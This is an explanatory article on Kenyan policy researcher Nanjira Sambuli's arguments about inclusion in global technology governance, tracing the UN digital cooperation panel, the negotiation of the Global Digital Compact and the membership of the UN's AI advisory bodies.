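# Nanjira Sambuli on the UN Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI Initiatives

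## Sambuli and the UN process that led to the Compact

The Global Digital Compact (the Compact) is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation and artificial intelligence (AI). The member states of the United Nations (UN) adopted it in September 2024 as an annex to a broader agreement, the Pact for the Future. It traces back to June 2019, when a panel of 20 experts advised the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, on how governments, companies and others could work together on digital technology. The panel included Nanjira Sambuli, a Kenyan technology policy researcher who has since published essays on who shapes the rules for digital technology. Her essays raise the question, which now applies to the Compact and the UN's newer AI bodies, of whether they give the Global South more say or repeat existing imbalances. The Global South means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin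 America and the Pacific, taken as a political grouping.

Sambuli, a mathematician by training, worked as a research manager at iHub, a technology hub in Nairobi. There, according to the open science research network OCSDNet, she led studies of governance and technology and developed Umati, a project that monitored dangerous speech online in Kenya and Nigeria. She then went directly to the World Wide Web Foundation, according to her RightsCon conference profile, *Nanjira Sambuli*, and led its campaigns for equal access to the web. She is now a nonresident scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington.

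The Ford Foundation's *Nanjira Sambuli* profile lists her as a deputy on the Secretary-General's panel on women's economic empowerment in 2016-17 and a member of the digital cooperation panel in 2018-19. She also sits on the Gender Advisory Board of the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Nanjira Sambuli* profile. The first draft of the Compact, as summarised in Digital Watch's *Global Digital Compact*, invited that commission to consider how it could help put the agreement into practice.

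### Multilateral and multistakeholder governance

In multilateral governance, governments decide among themselves. For example, states negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and took on the duties in it. Multistakeholder governance also includes companies, civil society, academics and engineers. One example is the Internet Governance Forum, which a UN summit in Tunis established in 2005. It holds an annual meeting on internet policy that is open to all of these groups, but it cannot bind any of them.

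A small state has a seat by right in a multilateral negotiation, but in a multistakeholder forum its influence depends much more on whether it can pay people to attend, read the papers and follow the work between meetings. Sambuli (2021) raised this cost as a threat to inclusion in *The promises, pitfalls and potential of global technology governance*. The 2018-19 panel tried to combine the two approaches, which caused much of its difficulty.

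### The 2018-19 panel

Guterres announced the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation (the 2018-19 panel) on 12 July 2018. According to The EastAfrican's *Rwandan and Kenyan appointed to high-level panel on digital cooperation* (2018), his reason was that existing international cooperation was "unequal to the challenge" of digital change. He asked the members, who had nine months, to find gaps in policy, research and information, to contribute to public debate, and to propose ways for governments, companies, civil society, academics and engineers to cooperate better.

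The panel's chairs were Melinda Gates, a philanthropist who helped lead the Gates Foundation, and Jack Ma, the founder of the Chinese company Alibaba. Both had large fortunes from technology. Of the 20 members, including the chairs, six came from Europe, five from Asia and the Middle East, three from Africa, three from the United States, two from Latin America and one from Australia. The African members were Sambuli, Bogolo Kenewendo of Botswana and Akaliza Keza Ntwari of Rwanda. Seven members came from the Global South, on a generous count that includes Ma and a minister from the United Arab Emirates.

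Business had the most members, about seven, including executives from Google and eBay. Four members were serving ministers when Guterres appointed them, four came from universities or research funding, and four from charities, campaigning groups or philanthropy. The remaining member, Marina Kaljurand, was a former Estonian foreign minister who chaired a commission on the stability of cyberspace. All of them served in a personal capacity, according to the United Nations' *High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* page, so Kenewendo, then Botswana's trade minister, did not speak for Botswana.

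Observers judged this mix differently. In 2019, a columnist for the Association for Progressive Communications (APC), a civil society network, welcomed a panel that went beyond the usual participants in internet debates, but worried that its chairs were big names from the corporate and philanthropic sides of the technology industry and that most of its members were digital insiders. Sambuli was more positive in an interview with Voßmeyer (2020), *It Is Our Task to Ensure That Human Rights and Values Drive*, where she described the range of sectors, regions and ages as proof of the panel's cooperative purpose. Both views can be right, since a panel can include people from many regions who work in similar professions.

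The panel met in New York, Geneva and Helsinki between September 2018 and April 2019. It also sought outside views. Digital Watch's *The UN High-Level Panel on Digital Cooperation* describes visits to Silicon Valley, China, India, Kenya, Belgium and Israel, a public call that drew over 100 contributions, monthly online meetings, and regional discussions in Africa and Latin America. The African discussions involved the African Union Commission and the UN Economic Commission for Africa.

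On 10 June 2019 the members handed Guterres their report, *The Age of Digital Interdependence*. They made five sets of recommendations:

1. On the economy, they wanted every adult to have affordable access to digital networks by 2030, along with digital financial and health services. They also called for a platform to share "digital public goods", policies to include women and marginalised groups, and agreed measures of digital inclusion.
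2. On capacity, they proposed regional and global help desks where governments, civil society and companies could get advice on digital issues.
3. On human rights, they urged Guterres to review how existing human rights law applies to new technologies, and asked social media companies to respond to concerns about abuses. On AI, they wanted systems whose decisions people can explain and answer for, with audits to check them, and no delegation of life-and-death decisions to machines.
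4. On security, they proposed a Global Commitment on Digital Trust and Security, to strengthen norms for the responsible use of technology.
5. On cooperation itself, they asked Guterres to run an open consultation on new global mechanisms, with a "Global Commitment for Digital Cooperation" as a first goal for the UN's 75th anniversary in 2020.

The fifth recommendation leads most directly to the Compact. It also contained a remark that Guterres might appoint a technology envoy.

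### The three models in chapter 4

In chapter 4 of its report, the panel acknowledged that its members had not agreed on one design for the new mechanisms and offered three. EuroDIG reproduces the text in *4.2 Three possible architectures for global digital cooperation*. Some participants in the panel's discussions doubted that new mechanisms were needed and would have strengthened existing agencies instead.

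"Internet Governance Forum Plus" would have kept the existing forum and tried to fix two weaknesses. The forum produced little that anyone could act on, and few governments and businesses took part, especially from small and developing countries. An Advisory Group would choose a few issues to focus on each year, and a Cooperation Accelerator would bring together groups already working on the same problem. The largest change was a Policy Incubator. Anyone who saw a gap in regulation could report it to the incubator, which would check whether existing rules covered it and, if not, gather interested parties to draft a proposal for governments. An Observatory and Help Desk would pass requests for advice to the right bodies. The secretariat would be linked to the Secretary-General's office, tying the forum more closely to the UN.

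The panel's second model, the "distributed co-governance architecture", would have extended the way engineers set the internet's technical standards to the digital economy and society at large. In bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force, volunteers form a group around a problem, write a standard and publish it for others to adopt. Under the panel's model, temporary networks would write voluntary norms, permanent platforms would host the networks, and a loose "network of networks" would coordinate them and hold an annual forum. Governments could then turn the norms into law. The panel warned that the new networks would need broader representation, because the expert communities behind technical standards are fairly homogenous.

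The "digital commons architecture" drew on agreements about space, climate and the sea, which treat some resources as a shared responsibility. Work would proceed in tracks on particular problems, such as the use of AI in farming and health. A UN agency, an industry or academic consortium, or a multistakeholder forum would lead each track, and a small UN secretariat would organise an annual meeting to compare results. The meeting would issue guidance rather than rules, and its lessons could inform binding agreements elsewhere.

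Sambuli gave Voßmeyer the example of digital finance systems, which infer from people's data whether they are creditworthy and may misjudge those who mostly use cash. She said the chapter 4 models were meant to inform how the world weighs such costs against the benefits. Suppose a small country's government wants rules on this problem. With the first model, it could take the gap in its rules to the Policy Incubator and wait for a proposal. With the second, it could join or start a network of lenders, engineers and consumer groups, and use the resulting norm as a blueprint. With the third, it could bring its experience to a track on digital finance and use the track's guidance at home. Its own parliament would still pass the law in every case, but the models differ in who writes the text that parliaments copy.

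The models looked weakest for poorer countries here, because writing such texts takes staff and time. The APC columnist, who had co-written a report on developing countries' limited part in technology decisions about fifteen years earlier, judged all three so complex that only those with big resources could navigate them easily. The panel had seen this risk and wrote that every model would need specific mechanisms for the equitable participation of developing countries, women and other marginalised groups. It named trust funds as a common feature. But this left the poorest participants dependent on donors, because the first model's fund relied on voluntary contributions from governments, companies and others, and the third also depended on voluntary money, with possible fees for companies.

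### From the panel's report to the Compact

More than 100 governments and organisations responded to the report, and eight roundtables discussed its recommendations. The Internet Governance Forum held a consultation of its own, which, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *Report of the UN Secretary-General’s High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation* (2019) page, focused mainly on the first of the three models. The main steps after that were these:

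- In June 2020 Guterres presented the Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, which set out actions in eight areas, from universal connectivity by 2030 to global cooperation on AI.
- In September 2021, in the report *Our Common Agenda*, he proposed a Global Digital Compact for agreement at a future summit, as CIPIT's *Towards an Inclusive Digital Future* recounts.
- In October 2023 he formed the AI Advisory Body, a group of 39 experts who wrote *Governing AI for Humanity*.
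- In September 2024 the member states adopted the Compact by consensus, as noted in Digital Watch's *Open Forum #48 Implementation of the Global Digital Compact* (2025).
- In 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 experts of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel).
- In July 2026 governments and others met for the first time in the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue), a forum that ORBICOM (2026), a network of UNESCO professors of communication, traces to General Assembly resolution 79/325.

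The two newest bodies came out of the same process as the Compact. The Compact's first draft in April 2024 already proposed an international scientific panel on AI and an annual global dialogue.

Amandeep Singh Gill, an Indian diplomat, was involved at both the beginning and the end of this process. He led the 2018-19 panel's secretariat with Jovan Kurbalija of Serbia. By February 2023 he was the Secretary-General's envoy on technology, the title given in Carnegie Council's *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (2023). The envoy's office launched the public consultation on the Compact, which stayed open until 30 April 2023. The envoy also proposed an AI advisory panel, and Research ICT Africa's *What might a just AI global governance framework look like for Africa?* describes a version with 32 members.

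Gill oversaw only part of the process. His office gathered views from companies, campaigners and academics, but governments negotiated the text and made the decisions. According to Digital Watch, the ambassadors of Rwanda and Sweden led the negotiations from October 2022, and those of Sweden and Zambia led them from October 2023. One of the two ambassadors leading the talks was therefore always from an African country.

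Sambuli's three main texts on these subjects all came before the Compact. The interview with Voßmeyer appeared in February 2020, four months before the Roadmap. The 2021 essay on technology governance was part of a report that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published that December, according to Rural 21's *Development Co-operation Report 2021*. Guterres had proposed the Compact three months earlier, and its first draft was more than two years away. *Africa is a strategic techno-geopolitical theatre* (Sambuli, 2022) discussed the contest among great powers and technology companies for Africa's digital markets. It appeared in June 2022, before the two ambassadors had begun their work. The arguments in these texts can be used to assess the Compact, but they are not Sambuli's own assessment of it.

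Carnegie Council's *Envisioning Modalities for AI Governance* (2023), a submission to the UN technology envoy, lists Sambuli among the participants in two expert workshops in June 2023 and notes that participation did not imply endorsement of the proposal. *Digital Public Infrastructure* (Sang, Munga and Sambuli, 2025), published five months after the Compact's adoption, examines whether shared digital systems for identification, payments and data exchange suit African conditions.

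## What Sambuli argues about inclusion in global technology governance

Sambuli has discussed who makes the rules for technology in short essays, interviews and comments, most of them from 2020 to 2024. She wants the governments of developing countries to have a larger part in making these rules, because technology companies are unelected and only states can enforce international agreements. But she also accuses African governments of using digital laws against their own citizens. These views are hard to reconcile, since a government that represents its country in New York or Geneva may not represent its citizens.

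### The case for the UN

In the February 2020 interview with Voßmeyer, Sambuli argued for a strong UN role in digital cooperation because the UN has global reach, already works on security, human rights and development, and can bring governments into discussions that other sectors have begun without them. She also made the political argument that some technology companies had grown richer and more powerful than some countries, yet were "not elected by people". Governments, and the international organisations that take their mandates from governments, therefore had to join the discussion before trouble started.

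In the June 2022 essay on Africa, Sambuli used the war in Ukraine as an example. Google and Meta had restricted Russian state propaganda on their platforms, and Meta had relaxed its hate speech rules so that users in certain countries could post violent political comments about Russian officials. Sambuli objected that, whatever their reasons, the companies had made such decisions alone and answered to hardly anyone outside Western capitals.

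Sambuli wanted development projects to design solutions with communities, to fit local conditions, and did not want governments or the UN to design everything from above. When Voßmeyer asked what the 2018-19 panel's goal of affordable access for everyone by 2030 meant for marginalised groups, she pointed to groups in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the United States that had tired of waiting for governments and companies and had built their own internet networks. Although she argued for a larger government role in the same interview, she wanted regulators to remove rules that make such networks expensive to run.

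### How an open forum can exclude people

The central argument appears in the 2021 essay for the OECD, where Sambuli (2021) examined the common call for technology governance to be both multilateral and multistakeholder. Her reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Taking part in a multistakeholder forum requires money, staff and expertise, which many of those invited do not have.
2. The participants who turn up by default are therefore the well-resourced ones from each sector.
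3. Their dominance raises the cost of taking part for small and developing countries, local civil society and smaller companies, although nobody intends this.
4. A process that is open to everyone can therefore still exclude many of them, and so undermine the inclusion it promised.

The third step needs more explanation than the essay gives. One likely reason is that large delegations can write papers, propose wording and attend every preparatory meeting. An official who can afford only the annual meeting arrives after others have settled most of the text, and has to spend more to have the same influence.

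In *Five Challenges with Multistakeholder Initiatives on AI*, published by Carnegie Council in September 2021, Sambuli put the number of soft-law mechanisms in technology governance, meaning codes and principles that are not legally binding, at around 600. Working out which ones to join could be a full-time job, she wrote. She added that organisers of supposedly global initiatives often invited only Western countries and left out even China. The companies they invited were usually the largest, and the civil society groups were usually international organisations with offices in capital cities, which may know less about local conditions than smaller groups.

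Sambuli saw a problem with paying for poorer participants to attend. If a company pays for governments and campaigners to take part, they can hardly oppose its interests forcefully, and a meeting that looks diverse may have many people making the same case. Her point also applies to the trust funds in the 2018-19 panel's models, whose donors could gain influence over what a meeting discusses.

Neither essay contains figures on attendance or on who changed a forum's decisions, so the argument rests mainly on experience. Others with experience of these forums described similar problems. At an online session that Sambuli co-chaired in April 2021, recorded in Carnegie Council's *ICGAI* (2021), Trisha Ray of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank, named the language of proceedings and the cost of maintaining a presence as barriers. Helena Leurent, who led the campaigning network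 Consumers International, said that the consumer experts who help write technical standards are often volunteers.

The number of forums remains a problem. Cheney (2026), in *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector*, wrote that AI was being debated in dozens of global forums at once. Gill, the UN's technology envoy, admitted that this meant fragmentation. A small ministry would struggle to follow even a few dozen forums, though this count is not comparable with Sambuli's count of soft-law mechanisms.

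Sambuli saw a related inequality among companies. In 2024, *MIT Sloan Management Review* and Boston Consulting Group asked a panel of experts whether organisations were doing enough to expand their management of AI risks. *AI-Related Risks Test the Limits of Organizational Risk Management* reports that 62% of the panel disagreed that they were. Sambuli neither agreed nor disagreed. She thought large and leading companies were more likely to have the necessary capabilities, while the small firms that make up most organisations in many economies might lack both a risk team and the money to hire outside help. In her full answer, she added that firms might be prioritising more immediate risks, such as cybersecurity and data protection. If so, small firms could struggle both to influence a rule on AI risk and to comply with it.

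### Why she would start with governments

In the OECD essay, Sambuli proposed consulting developing countries before taking decisions, "starting with the governments". Many of these governments are experienced in multilateral negotiations but less so in multistakeholder ones. Sambuli wrote that they often see the multistakeholder approach as expensive and unlikely to produce anything enforceable, and that nobody had properly addressed their concerns.

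In her September essay, Sambuli argued that governments, civil society groups and companies can each claim legitimacy as representatives of people, because voters elect governments, donors support civil society groups and customers buy what companies sell. But only states have the authority to implement and enforce what is agreed. A forum without that authority can end up only discussing issues while powerful governments and companies make the real decisions in more exclusive places, such as the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos. Sambuli concluded in the Carnegie Council essay that multilateral and multistakeholder governance both have a role, and that the difficulty is combining them.

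However, multilateral talks can also be expensive. A government with two diplomats in Geneva cannot follow every negotiation there, even if it knows the procedures. Some multilateral groups also exclude most states. In Devex's *Mind the AI gap* (2026), Claire Melamed of the United Nations Foundation, a charity that supports the UN, said that over 100 countries had no place in forums where AI is discussed, such as the G7 and G20 summits. She called the UN the only platform where all governments can take part. Sambuli's argument therefore supports bodies that give every state a seat.

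Early consultation could also prevent mistakes that come from what Sambuli calls technology solutionism, the belief that more technology will solve a development problem. Her examples include investing in digital infrastructure where electricity is unreliable and giving schools new devices, which achieve little without sustained investment in trained teachers. An energy or education ministry could point out such gaps before a donor spends the money.

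She applied the same criticism to "leapfrogging", in which a country skips a stage of development that others went through. Countries can go straight to newer telephone networks, but they still need schools, health services and a dependable power supply. She also argued that cheaper internet access would not be enough, because women with less education and income would still have fewer chances to use it well or to create technology themselves.

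Governments can make these mistakes too, as Sambuli argued in *In Tech We Trust* (2023), an essay on Kenya published in The Elephant. In 2003 the Kenyan government began managing public money with a digital system called IFMIS. An audit covering 2010 to 2014 found no policy for managing the system's risks, no data encryption and no expiry dates for passwords. The officials who should have held its operators to account, including the Auditor General, had barely been involved. People later exploited such weaknesses in a scandal at the National Youth Service, which lost up to 1.4 billion Kenyan shillings. Small suppliers were still waiting for payment when Sambuli wrote. She believed the scandal also damaged young Kenyans' trust in government and contributed to their apathy before the 2022 election, although she offered no survey evidence for this.

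The Kenyan case weakens the argument for consulting governments first. The government had chosen the system itself and knew far more about Kenya than any foreign donor did, but it still left out the people who could have checked its work.

### Pressure from great powers and from governments at home

Sambuli's June 2022 essay begins with foreign pressure on Africa. China, the United States and the European Union all had programmes to invest in the continent's digital development. Google was laying a cable of more than 12,000 kilometres along West Africa, Meta was backing another with landings in 15 African countries, and the Chinese company Huawei could dominate the data centres behind government services. Sambuli warned that Africa's digital economy could become a pawn in a contest among these powers.

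Sambuli was particularly concerned about companies that own several layers of the internet. In Russia, Google and Meta had limited what people could do on their platforms. In Africa they would also own cables carrying the traffic, so a similar dispute could have wider effects. She accepted that Africa needed the cables and data centres, but wanted its governments to look closely at the terms on which companies provided them.

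African countries may have some bargaining power. Allen and Sambuli (2023) argued that the future of the American technology industry depends on gaining African customers. At the time, a little over a third of Africa's 1.4 billion people used the internet, and the population was forecast to reach 2.5 billion by 2050. *Why US tech giants need Africa*, the version published in IPS Journal, advised American companies to work with African researchers and civil society groups, and to invest in the continent's citizens as well as its businesses.

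Sambuli returned to rivalry among states in a comment on international AI standards for MIT Sloan Management Review's *A Fragmented Landscape Is No Excuse for Global Companies*, published after the EU's AI Act came into force in August 2024. In the panel's responses, 72% of members disagreed that countries were aligned enough on codes and standards for global companies to use AI responsibly. Sambuli was again neutral. She wrote that the many initiatives looked alike at first glance, but that "fierce geopolitical competition" affected how people interpreted them, and concluded that "the technological is political". On this view, even a developing country that helps write an international code may find that larger powers disagree about what it means.

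The 2022 essay is just as critical of African governments. Sambuli described cybersecurity laws that governments used to punish people for "insulting" presidents, taxes on digital transactions, and Nigeria's shutdown of Twitter. She also reported fears that agreements with Chinese companies would help governments monitor and repress their citizens. She wrote that ordinary Africans seemed to be pawns of their own governments as well as of the great powers.

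This makes it harder to defend consulting governments first. Suppose the UN asks developing countries for advice on online speech rules. A country with a law against insulting its president might ask for broad powers over harmful content. Consultation would then give that country more influence but leave its citizens with less protection. The same government might represent its people well on undersea cables, since neither wants a foreign company to cut their connection during someone else's war.

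Starting with governments makes most sense when the dispute is between countries, for example over infrastructure, investment or seats in an international body, and least sense when a government is in dispute with its own people, as with surveillance, censorship or internet shutdowns. Sambuli does not make this distinction herself, but it follows from her two criticisms.

Some people need both help from the state and protection from it. At the April 2021 session, Patrick Lafayette, who spoke about blind and visually impaired people in the Caribbean, said that disabled people there rely heavily on governments for care. They also worry about what governments and technology companies do with their personal data.

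### Whether governments can represent citizens

Two speakers at that session gave reasons to doubt an approach centred on governments. Eileen Donahoe, who directed a digital policy centre at Stanford University, said that multilateral governance was no longer enough, even if companies were added. Without civil society to represent people, she said, AI governance would have a "democracy deficit". Cordel Green, the head of Jamaica's Broadcasting Commission, said that large technology companies strongly influence governments' decisions and sometimes share their interests in defence and surveillance.

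Green's point does more damage to Sambuli's position, because her case for the UN depends on governments checking unelected companies. If companies already influence governments, consulting governments first gives the companies another way to shape the rules. Green also ran a public body in a small developing country, so his doubts came from experience with such governments. He wanted AI governance to work more like a social movement, with decisions spread across a network that included young people and local groups.

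Sambuli's writing contains a partial reply. Civil society groups are not elected either, and organisers often invite large, international ones, so giving them more seats could repeat the exclusion she described. A movement also cannot pass or enforce a law. Zlatko Lagumdzija, a former prime minister of Bosnia and Herzegovina, made a similar point at the session, calling it utopian to do without multilateralism.

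Lack of enforcement remains a problem for voluntary agreements. Tech Policy Press' *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* criticised the declaration from India's 2026 AI summit for having no way to track whether participants kept their commitments.

But Sambuli's statements suggest that she wanted citizens to help make the rules that governments enforce, and to hold governments to account. At the April session, she summed up the discussion as being about governance that "goes beyond governments but is enforced by governments". She also said that organisers usually include young people by having them "in the room but not at the decision-making table", and asked Green how to go further. In a 2023 essay in The Elephant, she called for transparency and accountability from both public and private actors.

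Her published proposals do not explain how this would work when a government supports a rule and local groups oppose it. They leave open which groups would count as representative and whether those groups' objections could stop the rule.

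## Whether the Compact gave the Global South more say

On 24 June 2026 Sambuli, by then also a senior advocacy officer at the Gates Foundation, hosted a day of talks at the UN in New York on digital public infrastructure, such as shared identification and payment systems. According to UN Web TV's *Digital Public Infrastructure Day* (2026), participants were to discuss how to act on commitments in the Compact. In her opening remarks, recorded in a United Nations transcript, she invited participants to register their projects on a UN portal so that they would be visible when governments review the Compact. She did not judge the Compact in these remarks.

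Sambuli had earlier warned that open forums favour those who can afford to take part, and that sponsors' money can limit what other participants say. Readers can check both claims against the Compact's consultations and drafts.

### The African consultations

Digital Watch's *Strengthening African voices in global digital policy* (2022) describes a session in early December 2022 which concluded that Africa's voice in these debates did not reflect the size of its population. The UN's first regional consultation on the Compact opened in Nairobi four days later. The Kenyan government, the German foreign ministry and the UN technology envoy's office organised it, according to the United Nations' *Report on the Global Digital Compact- Africa Consultations* (2022). Germany was also the partner for later meetings in Mexico and India. Its ambassador to Kenya, Sebastian Groth, said the priority was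 a political conversation about the digital future, not development aid.

German support does not seem to have stopped participants from voicing criticism. Linda Bonyo, who leads the Lawyers Hub, a Kenyan organisation working on law and technology, criticised policies imported without regard for local conditions, and named both Europe's interest in spreading its digital rules and America's interest in spreading its technology. Sambuli's warning was mainly about companies that pay for others to attend, so one government-backed meeting is only weak evidence against it.

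The attendance fits her other claim better. Most participants came from governments and civil society. Only three people were under 30, although a Google speaker told the meeting that the continent's median age is 19. Three preferred French to English, although French is an official language in much of West and Central Africa. At least 16 of the 39 answers to an anonymous survey came from people representing Kenya, and the other African answers came from about ten countries. The meeting was the consultation for the whole region, although holding it in Nairobi would naturally attract Kenyans.

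Participants asked for a Compact that was not elitist, funding for public participation, and more African representation in technical standards bodies. Nnenna Nwakanma of the Web Foundation, where Sambuli used to work, feared that governments would adopt the agreement without a workable plan. She had seen this happen with the Digital Solidarity Fund, an earlier scheme to pay for digital access in poor countries. She also doubted that the envoy's office had the mandate or capacity to carry out an African development agenda.

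African institutions prepared joint positions. The UN Economic Commission for Africa held a meeting in Cape Town on 4 and 5 July 2023 to agree on the continent's contribution (announced in its *Africa Regional Review Meeting on Africa’s Contributions towards Global Digital Compact*, 2023). The African Union adopted the African Digital Compact in July 2024, while the talks in New York continued. Joint positions let small countries share the work, since one delegation can study data rules while another studies finance. But governments have to settle their differences first, and may drop the points on which they cannot agree.

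### Following the drafts with a small delegation

The main dates show how much work the process required:

- December 2022 to March 2023: regional consultations in Kenya, Mexico and India
- 30 April 2023: deadline for written contributions
- July 2023: African meeting in Cape Town
- April 2024: first draft
- May 2024: UN Civil Society Conference in Nairobi, on the wider Pact for the Future
- 26 June 2024: second revision
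- By September 2024: fourth revision
- 22 September 2024: adoption

Suppose a small African country has one diplomat in New York who covers digital policy along with several other subjects. Each time a new draft arrives, she has to compare it with the last one and send the changes home. The ministries of communications, finance and justice have to reply before she can agree on a position with other African delegations and try to persuade the other UN members to accept it.

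In the 88 days between the second revision and adoption, negotiators produced at least two more revisions and the final text, which leaves an average of at most about 29 days per version. If ministries take two weeks to reply and the African delegations take another week to agree, a delegate from a small African mission has about a week left to persuade others. She also has to follow the Pact for the Future, which contains 56 actions of its own, while a large mission can give the Compact to a lawyer and a telecoms specialist and the Pact to someone else.

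The Global Observatory's *How Inclusive Is the Pact for the Future* (2024) notes that civil society groups took part in the Nairobi conference and in events just before the summit, but that member states negotiated and adopted the text. Even groups that could afford to attend both had no vote on the wording.

African governments had some influence at the end. When Russia proposed a late amendment to the Pact, the Republic of the Congo, speaking for the African states, moved that the General Assembly not consider it. Most members agreed, and the Assembly adopted the Pact and the Compact without a vote. This shows that a united bloc can protect an agreement, but it doesn't show that African governments got what they wanted into the text.

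### What changed in the text

The language on finance became weaker. The opening paragraphs of the second revision recognised the limited resources of developing countries and added that closing digital divides would need "adequate, sufficient and predictable means of implementation". In UN documents, "means of implementation" usually covers money, technology and skills. The opening of the adopted Compact keeps the recognition but leaves out the sentence about means. Elsewhere in the Compact, governments promised to develop new forms of finance that mix public and private money, but none committed to a specific amount.

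The word "predictable" mattered because a ministry that builds a rural network has to pay for electricity, repairs and staff for years after the towers go up. If it does not know whether the money will continue, it may build only what it can finish in one budget.

Developing countries made a procedural gain on data governance. One group in Nairobi had complained of "digital colonisation", in which Africans consume technology made elsewhere while others exploit their data. The adopted Compact set up a working group under the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development to discuss how countries should govern data. This gives developing countries a UN forum in which to argue for a share of the benefits, but the Compact does not entitle them to one, and the working group is another process they have to staff.

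One group in Nairobi wanted principles that were binding to some extent, but governments adopted a non-binding text. The Compact also could not meet the request for African experts to have seats in the International Organization for Standardization, which has its own members and procedures. Participants had more success with their request for a "living document", because governments agreed to review the Compact.

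### How supporters and critics judged it

Supporters stress that every member state accepted the same framework. Before 2024 a small country could cite many voluntary codes on digital technology but had helped to write few of them. It can now hold other governments to promises they made at the UN. Salima Bah, Sierra Leone's communications minister, said in June 2026 that her government had welcomed the Compact as a first step in bringing governments, development partners and companies together. Before the talks ended, Antonio Pedro, then acting head of the Economic Commission for Africa, said that players outside Africa dominated the benefits of new technologies, and that the consultations and clear goals could help to address such divides.

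Consensus gives a small state some power, because its diplomats can object to wording they dislike. But rich countries can object too, which may explain why the Compact is more definite about goals than about who pays for them.

Alison Gillwald of Research ICT Africa saw equity and redress eroded in the Compact, but thought that reaching consensus was perhaps a triumph. Redress, a central concern of her organisation, means correcting existing inequalities as well as giving everyone the same access from now on. In its *GDC submission*, Research ICT Africa presented its research as support for alternatives to policies that had failed to redress digital inequality and data injustice in Africa. It also held a webinar and invited comments on a French version, to try to reach more people than a written call in English would have. Gillwald's two judgements are compatible, because an agreement among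 nearly 200 governments with different interests can be an achievement even if it does less for the poorest than an earlier draft would have done.

Anita Gurumurthy and colleagues at IT for Change, an Indian research and advocacy group, were harsher. In *Global Digital Compact back sliding to a failed free market playbook*, written for Bot Populi when the text had reached its fourth revision, they criticised the Compact as a return to market-led policy, which they argued had neither spread growth to poorer people nor led companies to govern themselves. They have a good case on connectivity. Private investors build where they expect customers who can pay, so a plan that depends on them may miss the villages they have already passed over.

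African experience with digital payments supports part of their argument but complicates the rest. Sang and colleagues reported in 2025 that private companies drove most of the growth in these payments, and that Africa has almost half of the world's registered mobile money accounts. Companies can therefore reach many people whom banks had ignored, but many of their systems do not work well together. A 2024 assessment of 31 instant payment systems in Africa found that none had reached the highest level of inclusiveness and ten did not meet the minimum criteria. Better systems in Ghana and Tanzania showed how much central banks could help. The Compact's reliance on private investment is less of a problem where a public authority can make companies connect their systems.

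### Implementation in 2025 and 2026

Guilherme Canela De Souza of UNESCO said at a June 2025 forum, reported by Digital Watch, that work on the Compact could begin quickly because governments had built on existing frameworks. Building on existing frameworks also makes the Compact's effects hard to measure, since many projects now linked to it were under way before 2024.

Tanzania's instant payment system, for example, handled over 450 million transactions worth more than $12 billion in a year, according to the UN Development Programme (UNDP) representative at the June 2026 event. It was already one of the nine better-rated systems in the 2024 assessment. The Compact may have helped it grow, but did not create it.

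Bah said that 4G networks in Sierra Leone now reached about 90% of the population and that the civil registration authority's identification system covered about 80%. But some people within reach of a network may be unable to afford a phone or data. Bah also warned that separate government bodies might still launch duplicate identification programmes.

Speakers at the event disagreed about what was holding countries back. UNDP's representative said the biggest obstacle was a lack of finance and of projects ready for investment, not a lack of political will. Another minister on the panel gave more weight to governments' and institutions' willingness to change. Outside the event, UNDP's view gets some support from IT for Change's *Financing Digital Innovation Ecosystems in the Majority World* (2026), in which a speaker blamed weak public investment in many developing countries partly on huge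 debts and competing priorities.

UNDP responded with an 18-month programme to help African countries prepare projects and obtain finance, including loans on easier terms than the market offers. Such loans could speed up construction, but a government that already spends much of its budget on debt would still have to repay them. For that reason, the sentence about predictable means in the June 2024 draft would have been worth keeping.

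Money also affects who chooses the technology. Sang, Munga and Sambuli warned in 2025 that poorly planned support could create new dependence on outside experts and funders. They also objected to ready-made systems designed without regard for what African countries already had, such as Kenya's M-PESA mobile money service. These concerns apply to the Compact's commitment to invest in digital public infrastructure, though the three did not present them as criticism of the Compact. A country could meet that commitment by buying a system its own engineers cannot maintain.

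The idea may come from another developing country. India did much to make digital public infrastructure a global policy goal, especially while it led the G20 group of large economies in 2023. Nine of the 11 countries using MOSIP, an identification platform inspired by India's, are in Africa. India's influence is a gain for the Global South, but it does not by itself give Malawi or Sierra Leone more say. Smaller countries may now receive their plans from a large developing country instead of from Europe or the United States.

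Citizens, as well as governments, need a say in these choices. Research ICT Africa's *Reflections from the 2025 OGP Africa and Middle East Regional Meeting* (2025) suggested drawing on the national internet governance forums in Kenya, Uganda and Nigeria, which local communities largely run. It also called for plans to carry out the African Digital Compact alongside the global one. National forums would be cheaper to attend than meetings in New York, although governments could still ignore the forums' advice.

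Gill, the UN technology envoy, said governments would begin reviewing the Compact in late 2027 and continue into 2028. The portal Sambuli promoted will give them a list of projects. To judge whether poorer countries gained influence, they will also need to know who designed each system, who pays to run it, and whether the country could have refused it.

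## Whether the UN's AI bodies share influence more widely

In her September 2021 essay for Carnegie Council, Sambuli asked what legitimacy the convenors of AI initiatives have, and how they decide which issues to discuss and whom to invite. Her questions also apply to the AI Advisory Body, which Guterres formed two years later, because he chose its members himself and their advice led to the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue.

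### Who sat on the AI Advisory Body

Governments could nominate candidates for the body, and anyone else could answer a public call. Guterres chose 39 people from 33 countries out of more than 2,000 nominations, according to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*. They served in a personal capacity for 12 months from 26 October 2023. Under the terms of reference, donors, rather than the UN's regular budget, would fund the work.

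The two chairs were James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google, and Carme Artigas, a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation and AI. The United Nations' *Members of the High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence* also lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony, the founder of a small AI company and the president of a political risk consultancy. Business had about six of the 39 seats, a much smaller share than its seven of 20 on the 2018-19 panel. But three of the six worked for companies at the forefront of AI, which had a direct interest in any rules the body might propose.

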